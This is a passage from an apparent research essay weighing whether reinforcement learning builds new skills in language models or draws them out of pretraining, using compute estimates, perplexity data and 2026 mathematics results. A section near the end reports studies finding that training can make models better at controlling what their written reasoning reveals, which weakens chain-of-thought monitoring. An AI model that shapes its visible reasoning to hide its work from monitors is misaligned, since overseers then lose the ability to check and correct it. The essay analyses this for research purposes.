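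AlphaZero poses a more basic difficulty for the argument. A win, loss or draw carries at most 1.6 bits, yet AlphaZero learned to play chess better than anyone who had studied centuries of human games. It could do this because good play follows from the rules, which fit on a few pages. The number of bits measures what a learner is told from outside, not what it can work out by computing. Mathematics is similar, since a proof follows from axioms and rules of inference. But rewards for correct proofs, however many, would not teach a model facts about the world, such as when a particular treaty was signed.

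AlphaZero got more information from each game than GRPO gets from each answer. Its search gave the network a separate target for every move, while GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The information argument is therefore a good reason to expect reinforcement to be slow, but not a good reason to think it can't build new procedures in fields where a computer can check the results.

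### How much reinforcement do developers do?

For years, developers improved language models mainly by increasing pretraining. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased it by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and the leading companies then shifted towards reinforcement. The shift was gradual, and in June 2025 the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis still judged that companies generally spent little on reinforcement compared with pretraining.

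At least one model has since gone past that point. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the software company Cursor disclosed that it used more computing power on reinforcement for its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. Cursor increased reinforcement twentyfold on the same base. Digital Applied, a consultancy, concludes that the same is now true at leading AI companies, but a disclosure about one specialised coding model is weak support for that.

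The larger developers have disclosed less information relevant to this question. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That gives an upper limit on their total training compute, but not the share used for reinforcement learning.

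Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much computing each stage used, and whether reinforcement used more than pretraining can depend on whether they count chip time or arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pretraining and at 5% to 20% during reinforcement, because reinforcement involves generating so much text. If a company divided its chip time equally between the two, reinforcement would account for a third of the arithmetic at the middle of these ranges, but anywhere from 13% to 57% at the extremes.

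### What does more reinforcement buy?

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published a chart of AIME accuracy rising with the amount of computing used in training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces it beside a similar chart for the computing used while answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has compared the two and argues, in Epoch AI's summary, that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement to match the benefit of 100 times as much computing while answering. Epoch AI finds the comparison useful but replies that there is little data on how reinforcement scales.

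If the estimate is roughly right, recent progress from reinforcement was unusually cheap. A company that starts by spending 0.01% as much on reinforcement as on pretraining can increase that spending 10,000-fold and only double its total bill. Another 10,000-fold increase would multiply the bill by about 5,000. Gains from reinforcement could then slow because of cost, even if models still had plenty to learn.

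Ord also argues that reinforcement helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer answers. This complicates the comparison with base models, because one 64,000-token answer from a reasoning model uses as many tokens as 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a base model. Giving both models the same number of attempts would favour the reasoning model unless the base model could also write at length.

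If accuracy rises as reinforcement is scaled up, training could be drawing out existing abilities or building new ones. If it only draws them out, accuracy on a single attempt should level off near what the base model can achieve with a very large number of attempts. If it builds new procedures, accuracy could keep rising past that level. To tell which is happening, we would need the base model's many-attempt results on the same chart.

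OpenAI's product history is the nearest thing to a large experiment. SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

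That conclusion may be too strong, because the measurements have problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token would carry more of the text and be harder to predict. An equally good model would then go from 0.91 to about 1.01, so real progress in pretraining could look like no progress. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

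Even if the base model hardly changed, the improvement could still be large-scale elicitation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to hold this view. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the other methods used in modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and *An Alien Mind* (2026) describes early work on reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form chains of thought. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets a model access it. Pachocki has presumably seen comparisons that nobody outside OpenAI can make, but these descriptions are not experimental results.

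Public data on open-weight models allow a rougher calculation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. The reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose over time about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture.

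Roughly half the progress in these models came from sources other than better prediction, including reinforcement, supervised fine-tuning on answers from stronger models, and more compute when the models are used. Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to the leading closed models.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The most impressive abilities of current models are in mathematics, where reinforcement has the clearest rewards. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had seen a base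 model do anything comparable.

The absence of the proof from the pretraining data doesn't show that reinforcement built the ability to produce it, because a base model can also write things that nobody has written before. We would need to know how often Claude's base model could produce such a proof, which is hopeless to measure by ordinary sampling. One computer-checked version of the proof has 76,000 lines, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A model that got each line right 99.9% of the time would write the whole proof without a mistake about once in 10³³ attempts.

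Failing that test would be weak evidence of where the mathematical ability came from. A system that works with a proof checker can find its mistakes and correct them, so it doesn't have to write 76,000 correct lines in a row. A fair comparison would give the base model the same proof checker, computing power and help from a mathematician. The base model would probably also need some SFT, because base models don't reliably follow instructions, and then we would have to ask what the SFT had added.

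There is some evidence that better pretraining mattered. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February onwards.

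Small differences in log-perplexity matter because they add up over a text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times as likely, provided the passage resembles OpenAI's test set and the tokens are the same. If anything similar holds for mathematical arguments, better pretraining could make a step that was practically impossible to sample likely enough to appear, and reinforcement could then reward it.

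But OpenAI's models also differed in their post-training, so a threshold at 0.76 doesn't show that pretraining was responsible. The figure comes from OpenAI's models and test set, and it can't be applied to Claude. Developers could separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement by testing an older and a newer base model, each with a small and a large amount of reinforcement. If the newer base model needed only a little reinforcement to solve open problems, and the older one failed even with a lot, the success would be mostly due to pretraining. If success required both the newer base model and heavy reinforcement, there would be no sensible way to say how much was due to each.

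### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Researchers can get a closer look at what pretraining contributes by asking models to answer without writing out any reasoning, so that they have to do the work internally. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI examined how this ability depends on different parts of training. It improved as base models became better at predicting text, and also with some changes to the network's architecture. Reinforcement had its clearest effect on a different ability. It could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals, as could training on text written by other models.

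draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Newer models tend to have both better pretraining and more reinforcement, so a correlation across models can't fully separate the two.

These findings suggest that pretraining builds most of the computation a network can do without writing out steps, which fits the evidence that reinforcement-trained models reuse the base model's features. They don't show that reinforcement can't build such computation. Developers usually reward answers that follow long written reasoning, so training can increase the reward by improving the written steps, with little pressure to improve what the model can do without them. For example, the compressed steps in Abdulsalam's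 letter-rewriting network were new steps in its written reasoning. Reinforcement may also build a model's ability to control its written reasoning, although this could be an extension of the ordinary ability to follow instructions about style.

Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation premise to weaken as post-training grows, although they saw no sign in 2025 that the persona selection model was becoming a worse guide. They based that impression on informal use rather than measurement, and it concerns language models' character, not their skills.

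Marks and colleagues mention another reason why the character might stay familiar. Text about earlier AI systems enters the pretraining data of later ones, which can learn from it what an AI assistant is like. Skills can spread in the same way. If reinforcement teaches one model a new way of solving problems, and its solutions end up in the next model's pretraining data, the next base model will be able to produce such solutions before it receives any reward. A sampling test would then count the skill as elicited in the second model, even though reinforcement had built it in the first.
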